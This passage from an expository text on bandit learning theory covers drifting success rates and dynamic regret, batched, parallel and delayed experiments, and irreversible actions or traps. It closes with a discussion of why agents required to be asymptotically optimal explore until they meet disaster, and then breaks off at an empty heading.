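In the bandit problems so far, success rates never change, so a doctor can test a poor drug less and less often. But bacteria become resistant to some drugs, and a drug that used to fail may work against a new strain. If success rates drift, results from five years ago are weak evidence about today's patients. A drug the doctor no longer uses may also have become the best one, and the doctor can't learn this from patients on the current drug. The doctor therefore has to keep testing drugs that look worse.

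### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Dynamic regret compares the agent with someone who knows every arm's current mean and always pulls the arm that is best at that moment. If μ_{t,a} is the mean reward of arm *a* at decision *t*, μ*_t is the largest of these means and a_t is the arm the agent pulls, then

dynamic regret = Σ_t (μ*_t − E[μ_{t,a_t}]).

A comparison with the best single arm could hide a large loss. Suppose one drug cures everyone in the first half of the horizon and no one in the second, while another does the reverse. A doctor who always uses the first drug does as well as anyone who sticks to one drug, but cures only half the patients.

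No policy can do well if the means may jump arbitrarily at every decision. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore limit the total movement with a variation budget *V*:

Σ_t max_a |μ_{t+1,a} − μ_{t,a}| ≤ V.

A success rate that falls from 0.6 to 0.5 uses 0.1 of the budget, however quickly it falls. A return to 0.6 uses another 0.1. For budgets *V* between 1/*K* and *T*/*K*, Besbes and colleagues proved that every policy has dynamic regret of at least order (*KV*)^(1/3) · *T*^(2/3) on some problem.

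### A series of fresh bandits

The proof divides the horizon into blocks of *L* decisions. Within a block nothing changes, and one arm is slightly better than the rest. At the start of each block, a new best arm is chosen at random, so nothing the agent learned in earlier blocks helps it.

Each block is then a hard bandit problem of the kind behind the √(KT) bound for fixed environments. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, give a short version of the calculation. Leaving out constants, it runs as follows:

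- The hardest gap for a block of *L* decisions is √(K/L), and it costs the agent about √(KL) per block.
- There are T/L blocks, so the total loss is about T · √(K/L). Shorter blocks make it larger.
- Each change of best arm uses √(K/L) of the budget, so the blocks must satisfy (T/L) · √(K/L) ≤ V. The shortest length that does so is L = K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3).
- With this length, the total loss is (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

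For ten arms, a budget of 10 and a million decisions, the blocks are about 4,640 decisions long and the gap is 0.046. There are about 215 blocks, and each adds about 215 to the regret, for a total of about 46,000. The total for a fixed environment is about 3,200.

The constants reduce both figures. With the constant of 1/20 from the fixed-environment proof, and blocks resized for that proof's smaller gap, the guaranteed loss is about 3,700, compared with 158 when nothing changes.

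Over longer horizons, the loss per decision depends on whether the budget grows too. For ten arms, without constants, it is:

| Horizon | Nothing changes | V = 10 | V = T/100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0032 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.0046 | 0.046 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000003 | 0.0005 | 0.046 |

In the last column, the environment keeps changing at the same rate. The block length depends only on V/T, so it stays at about 4,640 and the agent keeps restarting equally often. As a result, the loss per decision never approaches zero. Besbes and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier result by Slivkins and Upfal (*Adapting to a Changing Environment*, 2008) for arms whose means follow a random walk.

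*Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) cites a result by Krishnamurthy and Gopalan that if no mean can move by more than δ per decision, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order δ^(1/3) · T. A drift a thousand times slower therefore reduces the loss per decision only tenfold.

Even the best possible agent can have linear dynamic regret. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with two arms. The first has a mean of 0.8, and the second has a mean of 0 or 1, decided by a fresh coin flip each time. An agent that knew every flip in advance would average 0.9, but no agent without that knowledge can average more than 0.8, so even the best one has dynamic regret of 0.1 × *T*. The second arm's rewards look exactly like those of an arm with a fixed mean of 0.5, and under that description always pulling the first arm has zero regret.

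### Policies that forget

An agent that uses old results may rely on outdated means, while one that discards them has fewer observations and so noisier estimates. Besbes and colleagues call this a trade-off between remembering and forgetting. Their policy, Rexp3, handles it by periodically erasing everything it has learned and starting again. Its regret matches the lower bound except for a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of arms.

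In simulations, two arms' success rates rose and fell in opposite directions, with a fixed variation budget of 3. Average regret over 20,000 runs grew roughly like T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

Wei and Srivastava adapted upper-confidence policies in three ways:

- **Restarts.** The agent runs MOSS, the policy that matches the fixed-environment bound, and restarts it every *L* decisions, with *L* as in the lower-bound proof.
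- **Sliding windows.** The agent uses only results from the last *L* decisions. If it has not pulled an arm for a while, few of that arm's results remain in the window. The arm's upper confidence bound then rises until the agent tries it again.
- **Discounting.** Each result loses a fraction 1/*L* of its weight at every decision. In the example above, a result loses half its weight after about 3,200 decisions.

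Restarts and sliding windows achieve regret of the same order as the lower bound. The guarantee for discounting is worse by a factor of log *T* because old results never disappear completely. However, discounting requires the agent to store only two numbers per arm. The constants in all three guarantees are large. In the ten-arm example, the proof for restarts guarantees only that regret stays below 2.4 million, which is more than the total reward available.

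Choosing *L* in these policies requires knowing *V*. Wang (2022) explains in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* that a wrong value can make regret much worse, or even linear. Wang also describes a method, published by Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo in 2021, that runs many copies of a policy, some for short periods and some for long ones, starting at random times. If a copy earns clearly more than the method's estimates allow, some arm must have improved. If recent rewards fall well below the estimates, some arm has probably got worse. In either case the method starts again. For several kinds of bandit, its regret is close to the lower bound even though it isn't given *V*.

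### Counting changes instead

Another way to measure change is to count how often a different arm becomes the best. If this happens *S* times, the achievable dynamic regret is of order √(KT(S + 1)), up to logarithmic factors. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) gives an algorithm that attains this rate without knowing *S*.

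The block construction with ten arms has about 215 changes, so the counting formula also gives about 46,000. The two formulas give different results when the changes are larger or smaller. Suppose the best arm changes only ten times, but each change moves a mean by a full point. The variation budget is still 10, so the variation formula again gives about 46,000, but the counting formula gives about 10,500.

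Suppose two nearly tied arms swap the lead at each of a million decisions, by a margin of 0.00001. The count of changes is then a million, and the counting formula exceeds the total available reward, even though always pulling one of these two arms loses at most 10 points. The count ignores the size of changes. A variation budget accounts for size, but it also includes changes that don't affect which arm is best.

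### Monitoring without noise

Random noise accounts for much of the difficulty in a fixed environment. If rewards had no noise, one pull of each of ten arms would reveal the best one for good. A result from October 2026 shows how much of the loss remains when the environment changes. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proved that, for budgets of at least 1, the best worst-case regret is of order

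(KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KVT),

apart from logarithms and up to a maximum of *T*. Here *Q* is a cap on the total noise, which is the largest variance among the arms at each decision, added up over the horizon. The first term is the cost of estimating the means from noisy rewards. The second is the cost of monitoring arms that might have improved. For ten arms, a budget of 10 and a million decisions, constants aside, the terms are:

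| Variance of each reward | Estimation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (a fair coin) | 29,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.0025 | 6,300 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

To see where the 10,000 comes from, suppose the agent checks all ten arms once every *H* decisions and otherwise pulls the arm that did best in the last check. The checks take KT/H pulls, each of which can lose up to a point. Between checks, an arm can improve without the agent noticing, which loses up to about *H* points for each unit of variation, or HV in total. The two losses are equal when H = √(KT/V), which is 1,000 here, and each is then 10,000. More precise measurements don't help, because the agent measures only the arm it pulls.

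Monitoring also costs something when nothing changes. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5. Another pays 0.25 but may at some unknown time jump to 0.75 and stay there. There is no noise, and the agent knows all this in advance. If it tests the second arm on average once every 25,000 decisions, it loses only 10 points over a million decisions without a jump. But if a jump comes early, the agent takes about 25,000 decisions to notice and loses about 6,250 points. Zhang proved that no policy can escape this trade-off, and that testing at random is optimal up to a constant. Zhang's formula gives, again without constants:

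| Regret allowed if nothing changes | Worst regret if the arm improves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 6,300 |
| 100 | 870 |
| 250 | 500 |

Not knowing how much the environment will change leads to an adaptation penalty. With no noise, an agent that knows nothing will change can keep its regret to about *K*, and one that knows to expect a moderate change can keep it to about √(KT). An agent that doesn't know which situation it is in can't do both. Zhang proved that on some problem its regret is at least of order (T/K)^(1/4) times what it could have achieved by knowing the budget. This factor is about 18 for ten arms and a million decisions, but the constant in front of it in the proof is only 1/128, so with ten arms the theorem guarantees a penalty only beyond about 2.7 billion decisions.

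Policies that don't need to know *V* can succeed despite this penalty because their guarantees allow regret of order √(KT) even when nothing changes, which leaves room for a good deal of monitoring. The conflict arises when a policy is also meant to achieve the much lower regret possible in an easy, unchanging environment.

### When change is predictable

The block construction picks each new best arm at random, whereas much real change follows a pattern. Demand for ice cream rises every summer, and a shop that knows this doesn't need to relearn it each year. One might therefore object that the lower bound overstates how much regret change causes.

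Jia, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, examined a weak kind of predictability. Requiring the means to move continuously doesn't improve the worst-case regret rate of T^(2/3), because a mean can still suddenly turn from falling to rising. If the direction of movement can also change only gradually, the rate falls to T^(3/5). At a million decisions, this reduces regret from 10,000 to about 4,000, ignoring constants and the number of arms. The lower bound approaches √T as the drift becomes smoother, and Jia and colleagues conjecture that policies can match it.

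Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, give a more general answer for a Bayesian agent that knows the probabilities of every possible course of change. They measure unpredictability by the entropy rate of the best action. This is the average uncertainty about which action will be best next, for someone who knows which actions were best up to now. In the long run, Thompson sampling loses at most

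σ · √(2 · K · entropy rate)

per decision, where σ measures the noise and is at most 1/2 for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose that at each decision there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of the nine other arms, all equally likely, becomes the best. The entropy rate is then about 0.0012 and the bound is 0.079 per decision. If changes instead come exactly every 10,000 decisions, the bound falls to 0.033. If the agent also knows which arm will be best next, the bound is zero.

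Knowing when changes will come is therefore not enough to avoid loss. In the block construction too, the agent can know exactly when each block begins, and its loss comes entirely from not knowing which arm will be best next. Min and Russo also proved that if the best action changes every τ decisions on average, with τ at least *K*, there are problems on which every policy loses at least a constant times σ · √(K/τ) per decision. A correct model of the drift can't remove this loss, because the agent in the proof already has one.

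News recommendation is an example. In a dataset from Yahoo, the website had 19 to 25 articles to choose from at a time, and an article stayed available for 17.9 hours on average. A publisher knows when a new article arrives and can estimate its likely popularity from past articles, but still has to show it to some readers to find out whether it is unusually popular. In Min and Russo's model with 25 places for articles, the place that holds the most popular article changes about twice in an average article's lifetime, although the publisher replaces about 25 articles in that time.

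Much of the variation in an environment may not affect regret. Min and Russo simulated a test of two website designs in which fast swings affected both designs equally, while slower swings affected each separately. In one run of 1,000 periods, which design was better changed only five times. Making the shared swings faster or slower had almost no effect on regret.

In *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) studied environments in which all the arms change at the same time. An agent can then detect a change from the arm it is already pulling, so it doesn't need to force itself to test the others. It still has to learn which arm is best after each change. This way of detecting changes wouldn't work in Zhang's example, where the familiar arm keeps yielding 0.5 whether or not the other one has improved.

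If the best action changes too quickly to follow, an agent may do better not to track it. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) introduces a policy that, as Min and Russo describe it, explores less when the environment changes rapidly. Min and Russo themselves suggest aiming for a simpler target, such as the best sequence of actions with only a few switches, or a sequence that switches only when the current action falls behind by more than a set amount. The agent loses some reward by not always choosing the best action, but it has much less to learn.

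## Experiments run in batches, in parallel or with delayed results

The policies described so far need each result before the next decision. Real trials rarely work that way, because a treatment may take months to show an effect and the doctor sees other patients in the meantime. If each result takes six months and the doctor waits for every one, a trial with 1,000 patients lasts 500 years. Treating all 1,000 at once takes six months, but no patient benefits from what happened to the others.

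A batch is a group of experiments that the agent chooses before seeing any of their results. In a clinical trial, the number of batches determines how long the trial lasts, and the number of patients determines how much evidence it can produce.

### How much a few batches achieve

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, studied two arms and a policy that fixes the sizes of its *M* batches in advance. Apart from logarithms, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

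T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

Zijun Gao and colleagues extended this to any number of arms in 2019. For two arms and a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

| Batches | Patients treated by the end of each batch but the last | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 and 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 | 1,600 |
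| One per patient | – | 1,000 |

With two batches, the doctor splits the first t₁ of T patients equally between the treatments and gives everyone else whichever did better. If one treatment is far better, the first batch loses up to about t₁ recoveries. If the treatments differ by only about 1/√t₁, the first batch is too small to show which is better. The doctor may then give nearly everybody the worse one, losing about T/√t₁ recoveries. The two losses are equal when t₁ is T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million patients.

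A third batch lets the doctor continue the comparison if the first results are unclear. The three possible losses are now t₁, t₂/√t₁ and T/√t₂, where t₂ is the number of patients treated by the end of the second batch. The batch sizes in the table make all three about 2,700.

The lower bound rests on the fact that an agent can't use any results from the current batch. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) gives a version for *K* arms with rewards of 0 or 1. For any gap Δ up to 1/8, every policy has, on some problem, a regret of at least

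(Δ/4) · Σ_j b_j · exp(−c · t_{j−1} · Δ²/(K − 1)).

Here b_j is the size of batch *j*, t_{j−1} is the number of decisions before it, and *c* is a constant. The exponential reflects how likely the agent is to choose wrongly given the earlier results. If Δ is about √(K/t_{j−1}), this chance is still substantial, and the agent loses about b_j · √(K/t_{j−1}) in batch *j* alone. Making one batch smaller to reduce its loss makes another batch larger.

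The constants in the two-arm proof by Perchet and colleagues give a smaller figure than the one in the table. For a million decisions in two batches, with bell-curve rewards of standard deviation 1, the proof guarantees a regret of at least about 1,800, whatever the size of the first batch.

Regret with *M* batches exceeds √T by a factor of T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))). Each extra batch roughly halves the exponent, so about log₂ log *T* batches reduce the factor to a small constant. The factor is about 1.6 with four batches for a million patients or five batches for a trillion.

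Perchet and colleagues calculate that in a study measuring infections six months after treatment, their batches would take 1.5 years. UCB2, a version of UCB that updates less and less often, could need 56 batches, or 28 years. In their simulations with normally distributed rewards, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, five batches also gave lower regret than UCB2, which used about 50.

A few batches are enough even when there are infinitely many options, such as the possible doses of a drug, provided that similar doses have similar effects. For a million patients and one drug, the rates in *Memory–Batch Tradeoffs in Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) give a regret of about 32,000 with two batches, 14,000 with three and 10,000 with full adaptivity, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound holds even if the agent can choose each batch's length during the trial.

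### Easy problems need more batches

Suppose one treatment cures 80 percent of patients and the other 30 percent. For a million patients, the Lai–Robbins formula gives only about 24 patients on the worse treatment, a loss of 12 recoveries. With the four batches in the table, the doctor gives the worse treatment to 800 patients before reading any results, and loses 400 recoveries. That loss is well within the worst-case guarantee of 1,600, but large for such an easy problem.

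To do well at every gap, a policy needs a batch to end soon after enough evidence has accumulated, whether that takes 20 patients or 200,000. If each batch ends after *q* times as many patients as the one before, the policy continues testing for at most about *q* times as long as necessary. Covering *T* patients in *M* batches requires *q* to be about T^(1/M). For a million patients, *q* is about 32 with four batches, 10 with six and 2.7 with 14.

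Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, analysed such a policy for *K* arms. In batch *i* it pulls each remaining arm about q^i times, then drops the arms that are clearly worse than the leader. Its regret is at most

9 · T^(1/M) · log(2KTM) · Σ_a 1/Δ_a,

where the sum covers the suboptimal arms. About log *T* batches are therefore enough for regret of the same order as with full adaptivity. Esfandiari and colleagues also cite a proof by Gao and colleagues that at least order log *T* / log log *T* are necessary.

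In *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling*, Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan (2021) let the agent's choices determine when a batch ends. Their policy draws from the same posterior distributions throughout a batch and updates them when any arm's pull count reaches the next power of two. For two arms and a million decisions, this takes at most about 40 batches. The policy still attains asymptotically optimal regret, and in their experiments it did better than policies with the same number of equal-sized batches.

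These results depend on success rates staying fixed. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that if rewards can change arbitrarily, every policy that splits *T* decisions into *M* batches has regret of at least order *T/M*, even compared with the best single arm. With four batches and a million decisions, one batch contains at least 250,000 decisions. Suppose two arms pay nothing outside that batch, but one of them, chosen at random, pays 1 on every pull within it. The agent must choose every pull in the batch before seeing any of these rewards, so it loses at least 125,000 on average.

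An agent may also need to limit how often it changes arms. A shop can read its sales figures every day, for example, but it may annoy customers if it keeps changing its prices. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints*, found that a limit on switches has much the same effect as a limit on batches, even if the agent sees every result immediately. With ten arms, fewer than ten switches leave worst-case regret linear in *T*. Ten switches reduce it to order T^(2/3), as two batches do, and 19 reduce it to order T^(4/7), as three batches do. The 11th to 18th switches barely help, because comparing all ten arms again takes about nine more switches.

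### Many agents that rarely communicate

*Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies *k* agents that pull arms in parallel to find the best one. Performance is measured by the number of pulls per agent, not the reward lost. If the agents share results only once, after their last pull, they can be about √*k* times as fast as a single agent. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the best speed-up possible in general when agents share results once.

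The agents can't simply divide the work equally, because a single agent saves many pulls by dropping bad arms early. Suppose there are 1,000 drugs, where the second best is 0.01 worse than the best and the other 998 are 0.5 worse. Ruling out a drug with gap Δ takes about 1/Δ² pulls, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent that reads every result needs about four pulls for each bad drug and 10,000 for each of the top two, or about 24,000 in total. A fixed plan that treats all the drugs alike needs 10,000 pulls of each, or ten million. More than 400 agents would have to share this work to match the single agent's speed.

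Hillel and colleagues' policy avoids some of this waste by giving each agent a small random selection of arms. With 10,000 agents, each would test 60 of the 1,000 drugs and then spend half its pulls measuring its favourite more precisely. About 600 agents would have the best drug in their selection. When the agents share their results, they consider only drugs that more than 100 of them picked as their favourite, and choose the one with the highest average.

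Sharing results more often helps considerably. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, gave a policy for a fixed deadline whose speed-up with *R* rounds of work is about k^((R−1)/R). For 10,000 agents, apart from logarithms, this gives:

| Times the agents share results | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 460 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 4,000 |

They also proved that a speed-up close to *k* requires at least order log *k* / log log *k* rounds. In their hard problem, about half the arms have a gap of 1/4, a quarter have a gap of 1/8, and so on. The agents can't concentrate on the arms closest to the best one until they have identified and dropped the others.

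If the agents have to reach a given level of confidence instead of meeting a deadline, the number of rounds depends on the smallest gap Δ. Tao and colleagues showed that a nearly full speed-up takes log(1/Δ) rounds, up to smaller logarithmic factors. The agents don't know in advance how hard the problem is, so they can't tell how large their first batch should be.

Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, proved a lower bound on batches for each particular problem. They measure difficulty by T*, the number of pulls needed per unit of log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of naming the wrong arm. Their theorem concerns policies that use few pulls on every problem with a difficulty above some value T_min. For small δ, the expected number of batches is at least of order

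log(T*/T_min) / (log log(T*/T_min) + log *C*),

where *C* depends on the number of arms, the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest, δ and how many more pulls the policy uses than necessary.

The proof uses a series of problems, each harder than the last. A batch small enough to avoid waste on one problem is too small to solve the next, and the agent can learn little from its results about which problem it faces. Each increase in difficulty can therefore require another batch.

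Tuynman and Degenne also give a policy that needs about log(T*/T_min) batches, or at most five if T* is known from the start. Reducing the gap between two arms from 0.1 to 0.001 makes T* 10,000 times larger but adds only 9.2 to its logarithm. With the theorem's constants, the lower bound at 99 percent confidence is less than one batch even over this range, so it mainly shows how fast the required number of batches grows.

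### Delayed results

When results arrive late, an agent can keep acting while it waits. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed how to convert any bandit policy into one that tolerates delays. If R₀(T) is the original policy's regret without delays, the new policy's regret is at most

R₀(T) + Σ_a Δ_a · E[G_a],

where G_a is the largest number of results from arm *a* that are outstanding at any one time.

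The new policy stores the results from each arm in a queue and runs the original policy on them. When the original policy chooses an arm whose queue is empty, the agent pulls that arm until a result arrives. This may cause unnecessary pulls, but never more than the number of outstanding results for that arm.

Suppose a doctor treats one patient a day, each result takes 180 days, and the recovery rates of two treatments differ by 0.1. At most 180 results are outstanding at any time, so the delay adds no more than 18 lost recoveries, however long the trial lasts. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the doctor has to treat the first 180 patients without any results. If the two treatments are equally likely to be the better one, an average of 90 of these patients get the worse treatment, for an expected loss of 9 recoveries. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*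 (2025) lists a general lower bound for constant delays with an extra term of this size.

Treating ten patients a day would shorten a trial of 10,000 patients from 27 years to less than three. But up to 1,800 results would then be pending at once, and the upper limit on additional lost recoveries would rise to 180.

Delays that vary at random make little difference to this argument. Joulani and colleagues show that over a million decisions with an average delay of 180 decisions, the expected maximum number of outstanding results is at most about 308, even if a few results take extremely long to arrive.

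Delay does more harm when rewards can change arbitrarily, because old results may no longer apply. The best achievable regret is then of order √(KT) + √D, where *D* is the sum of all the delays. For two arms, a million decisions and a constant delay of 180, the first term is about 1,400 and the second about 13,400.

An agent can also learn from an experiment before it ends. Grover, Markov and colleagues (2018), in *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback*, looked for the charging method that gives a battery the longest life and the best settings for an optimisation program. Their policy uses early measurements from an unfinished test whenever these make its estimates more precise. On average, this reduced total testing time by 15.6 percent for the batteries and 80.8 percent for the program. With several tests running in parallel, the savings were 20.7 and 87.6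 percent.

### When each result determines the next experiment

An agent can test all the arms of a bandit at once because they are all available from the start. But in a long task, it may not know which experiment to run next until it has read the previous result.

Suppose the combination lock with the warning light, which shows the first wrong action, has 500 steps and two actions per step. With 1,024 simultaneous attempts, an agent can try every combination of the next ten steps. One attempt gets all ten right, and its next action reveals the eleventh step. In the worst case, the agent needs:

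| Simultaneous attempts | Steps learned per round | Rounds to learn the sequence | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 46 | 47,000 |
| About 1 million | 21 | 24 | 25 million |
| About 1 billion | 31 | 17 | 18 billion |

Doubling the number of simultaneous attempts adds only one step of progress per round. The first thousandfold increase makes learning about 11 times faster, but a second only about doubles that speed.

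Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. They considered policies whose regret over *N* episodes is at most √N times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. With *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, such a policy needs at least order

H / log_A N + log log N

batches. The second term is the same as for a bandit, and the first comes from the length of the task.

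The proof places several locks one after another, with all the reward behind the last. Each lock is so long that *N* episodes planned in advance would almost certainly fail to open it. The results of one batch can show the agent how to open the current lock, but they contain no information about the next one, so each lock requires a new batch. With two actions and a million episodes of 1,000 steps, the construction has 12 locks and the agent needs at least 11 batches. With ten actions, it has 35 locks and the agent needs at least 34 batches.

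Zhang and colleagues also gave a policy that needs only about H + log log N batches. Its regret is eventually of order √(SAH³N), where *S* is the number of states, but the regret bound has other terms with very large coefficients. With ten states, ten actions and 20 steps, the bound exceeds the total available reward until about 10²³ episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

An agent may need several batches of queries even when the features are known. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) studies problems with *d* features and agents whose number of queries is polynomial in *d*. Researchers already knew that one batch is not always enough for such an agent. The paper proves that the agent may need at least order log log *d* batches. This bound grows extremely slowly, but it means that no fixed number of batches is enough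 for every *d*.

Some problems without long action sequences also need many rounds. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies how to learn one model that must work well for *k* different populations. If some model in the class makes no errors on any of them, about log *k* rounds of sampling are enough. For the harder case where no such model exists, the paper introduces a more general optimisation problem, in which the learner can search only a limited region before it needs new data. It proves that the number of rounds needed for this general problem grows at least as fast as a power of *k* in the worst case.

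## Actions that cannot be undone

The regret bounds so far assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, as a doctor who gives one patient the wrong drug can give the next patient the right one. Some actions make recovery impossible, and the loss from a single one can grow in proportion to the horizon, whatever the agent learns afterwards.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors that look the same and can never come back. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 at every decision, and behind the other it receives 0. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and Leike credits it to a 2005 example by Marcus Hutter.

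If both arrangements are equally likely, any agent picks the wrong door with probability 1/2, so its expected regret is *T*/2. No policy can therefore guarantee less than *T*/2 in the worst case, and flipping a coin achieves exactly that. Over a million decisions, this is a regret of 500,000, compared with about 1,400 for the hardest two-armed bandit, using the rate √(KT) and ignoring constants.

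A bandit agent learns from a few bad pulls and uses what it learned in later pulls. Here the agent observes nothing that distinguishes the doors until after it has made the only choice that matters, so even a Bayes-optimal agent with a correct prior loses *T*/2.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which the agent can put off the dangerous action. In one environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step as long as it repeats action *a*, but taking action *b* even once traps it in a state where the reward is always 0. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. Every policy has linear regret in at least one of the two.

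The state that gives a reward of 0 for ever is a trap, a state from which no later behaviour can recover the reward lost by entering it. A trap doesn't have to be fatal. If a drug permanently damages a patient's kidneys, so that every later week scores at most 0.9 instead of 1, the patient loses at least 0.1 per week for life, and regret still grows linearly.

### How standard guarantees rule out traps

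Most theorems about regret exclude traps by assumption. Some assume resets, which limit the loss from a mistake to one episode's reward. Theorems without resets, such as those of Jaksch and colleagues, require a finite diameter, which means the agent can always get back after a wrong step. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the guarantee no longer applies.

In bandits, one pull doesn't affect the next, so bounding the expected loss from each pull is enough to limit the harm from exploring. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, trying each of ten arms once loses at most 10 points, which hardly matters over a million decisions.

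Leike states a more general condition called recoverability. It compares an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to some time with one that has behaved optimally. If both behave optimally from then on, the difference in their expected future reward must shrink to zero as that time gets later. Under this condition and some mild assumptions about discounting, an agent whose behaviour approaches the optimum has sublinear regret.

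How much a mistake matters depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose recovering from any mistake takes 100 steps. If the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, those 100 steps become a negligible part of the future it considers. With a fixed discount factor, recovery time would become negligible only if the environment allowed faster and faster recovery.

One can also redefine regret to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. But this makes traps harmless by definition. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent behind the wrong door then counts as a success, because it could do nothing better there.

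These assumptions affect how an agent behaves if it meets a real trap. Kosoy notes that policies designed to have sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. Suppose an agent picks a random action 1 percent of the time, and one of its ten actions is fatal. Its chance of survival is 37 percent over 1,000 decisions and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000.

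### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret. It ignores past losses and requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is. In the strong form, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position with probability 1. In the weak form, the shortfall only has to approach zero on average over time. An agent in a trap easily meets both requirements.

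The hard part is to meet them in every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Thompson sampling achieves the weak form. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed the first agent known to achieve the strong form, provided that it doesn't look further and further ahead over time. This agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it sometimes explores for many steps in a row.

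The same three researchers then proved that such a guarantee is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that for an agent with the strong guarantee, with probability 1, every possible event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to it.

An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, some situation must recur infinitely often, and following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps from that situation must cause the event with probability at least some ε > 0. The event becomes inaccessible if these opportunities run out.

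Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its actions can no longer lead to its own destruction. The term suits agents such as people and autopilots, whose ordinary abilities could also lead to disaster. For example, an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane is probably no longer flying it. The term would not suit a chess program, which never had any way to destroy itself.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Otherwise the agent might already be getting nearly maximal reward and have no reason to explore further.

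The proof compares two environments, as the proof of the Lai–Robbins theorem does. Suppose an agent has pulled a certain lever five times and will never pull it again, although the agent keeps passing it. A second environment is identical up to the sixth pull and then pays the maximum reward for ever. The agent's record is the same in both environments, so it never makes the sixth pull in the second one either. Each time it passes the lever there, it falls short of the best achievable value by more than some fixed amount. Because the second environment is computable, this contradicts the guarantee.

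The agent must therefore pull the lever infinitely many times. The same argument applies to any computable plan of fixed length that the agent has infinitely many chances to carry out. If one such plan has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

Exploring less and less often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose again that one of ten actions is fatal, and that the agent chooses it only by random exploration:

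| Chance of a random action at decision t | Random actions planned over 1 million decisions | Chance of surviving 1 million decisions | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 1/t | 14 | 23% | 0 |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 84% | 84% |

With the last schedule, the agent probably survives, but only because it soon stops exploring. It can't be asymptotically optimal, since it will miss anything that more exploration would have revealed. Even the 1/*t* schedule explores too little in some computable environments, because some opportunities arise less and less often.

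The weak form of the guarantee leads to nearly the same result. The event either happens or stops being accessible at a steady rate.

The theorem gives no timescale, so the disaster might lie far beyond any period we care about. It also applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. An agent that can rule out the imagined environment with the lever has no reason to keep pulling it. The result is therefore mainly an argument against demanding the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring, as AIXI can, even though it may then miss something better.

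### Losses without a limit

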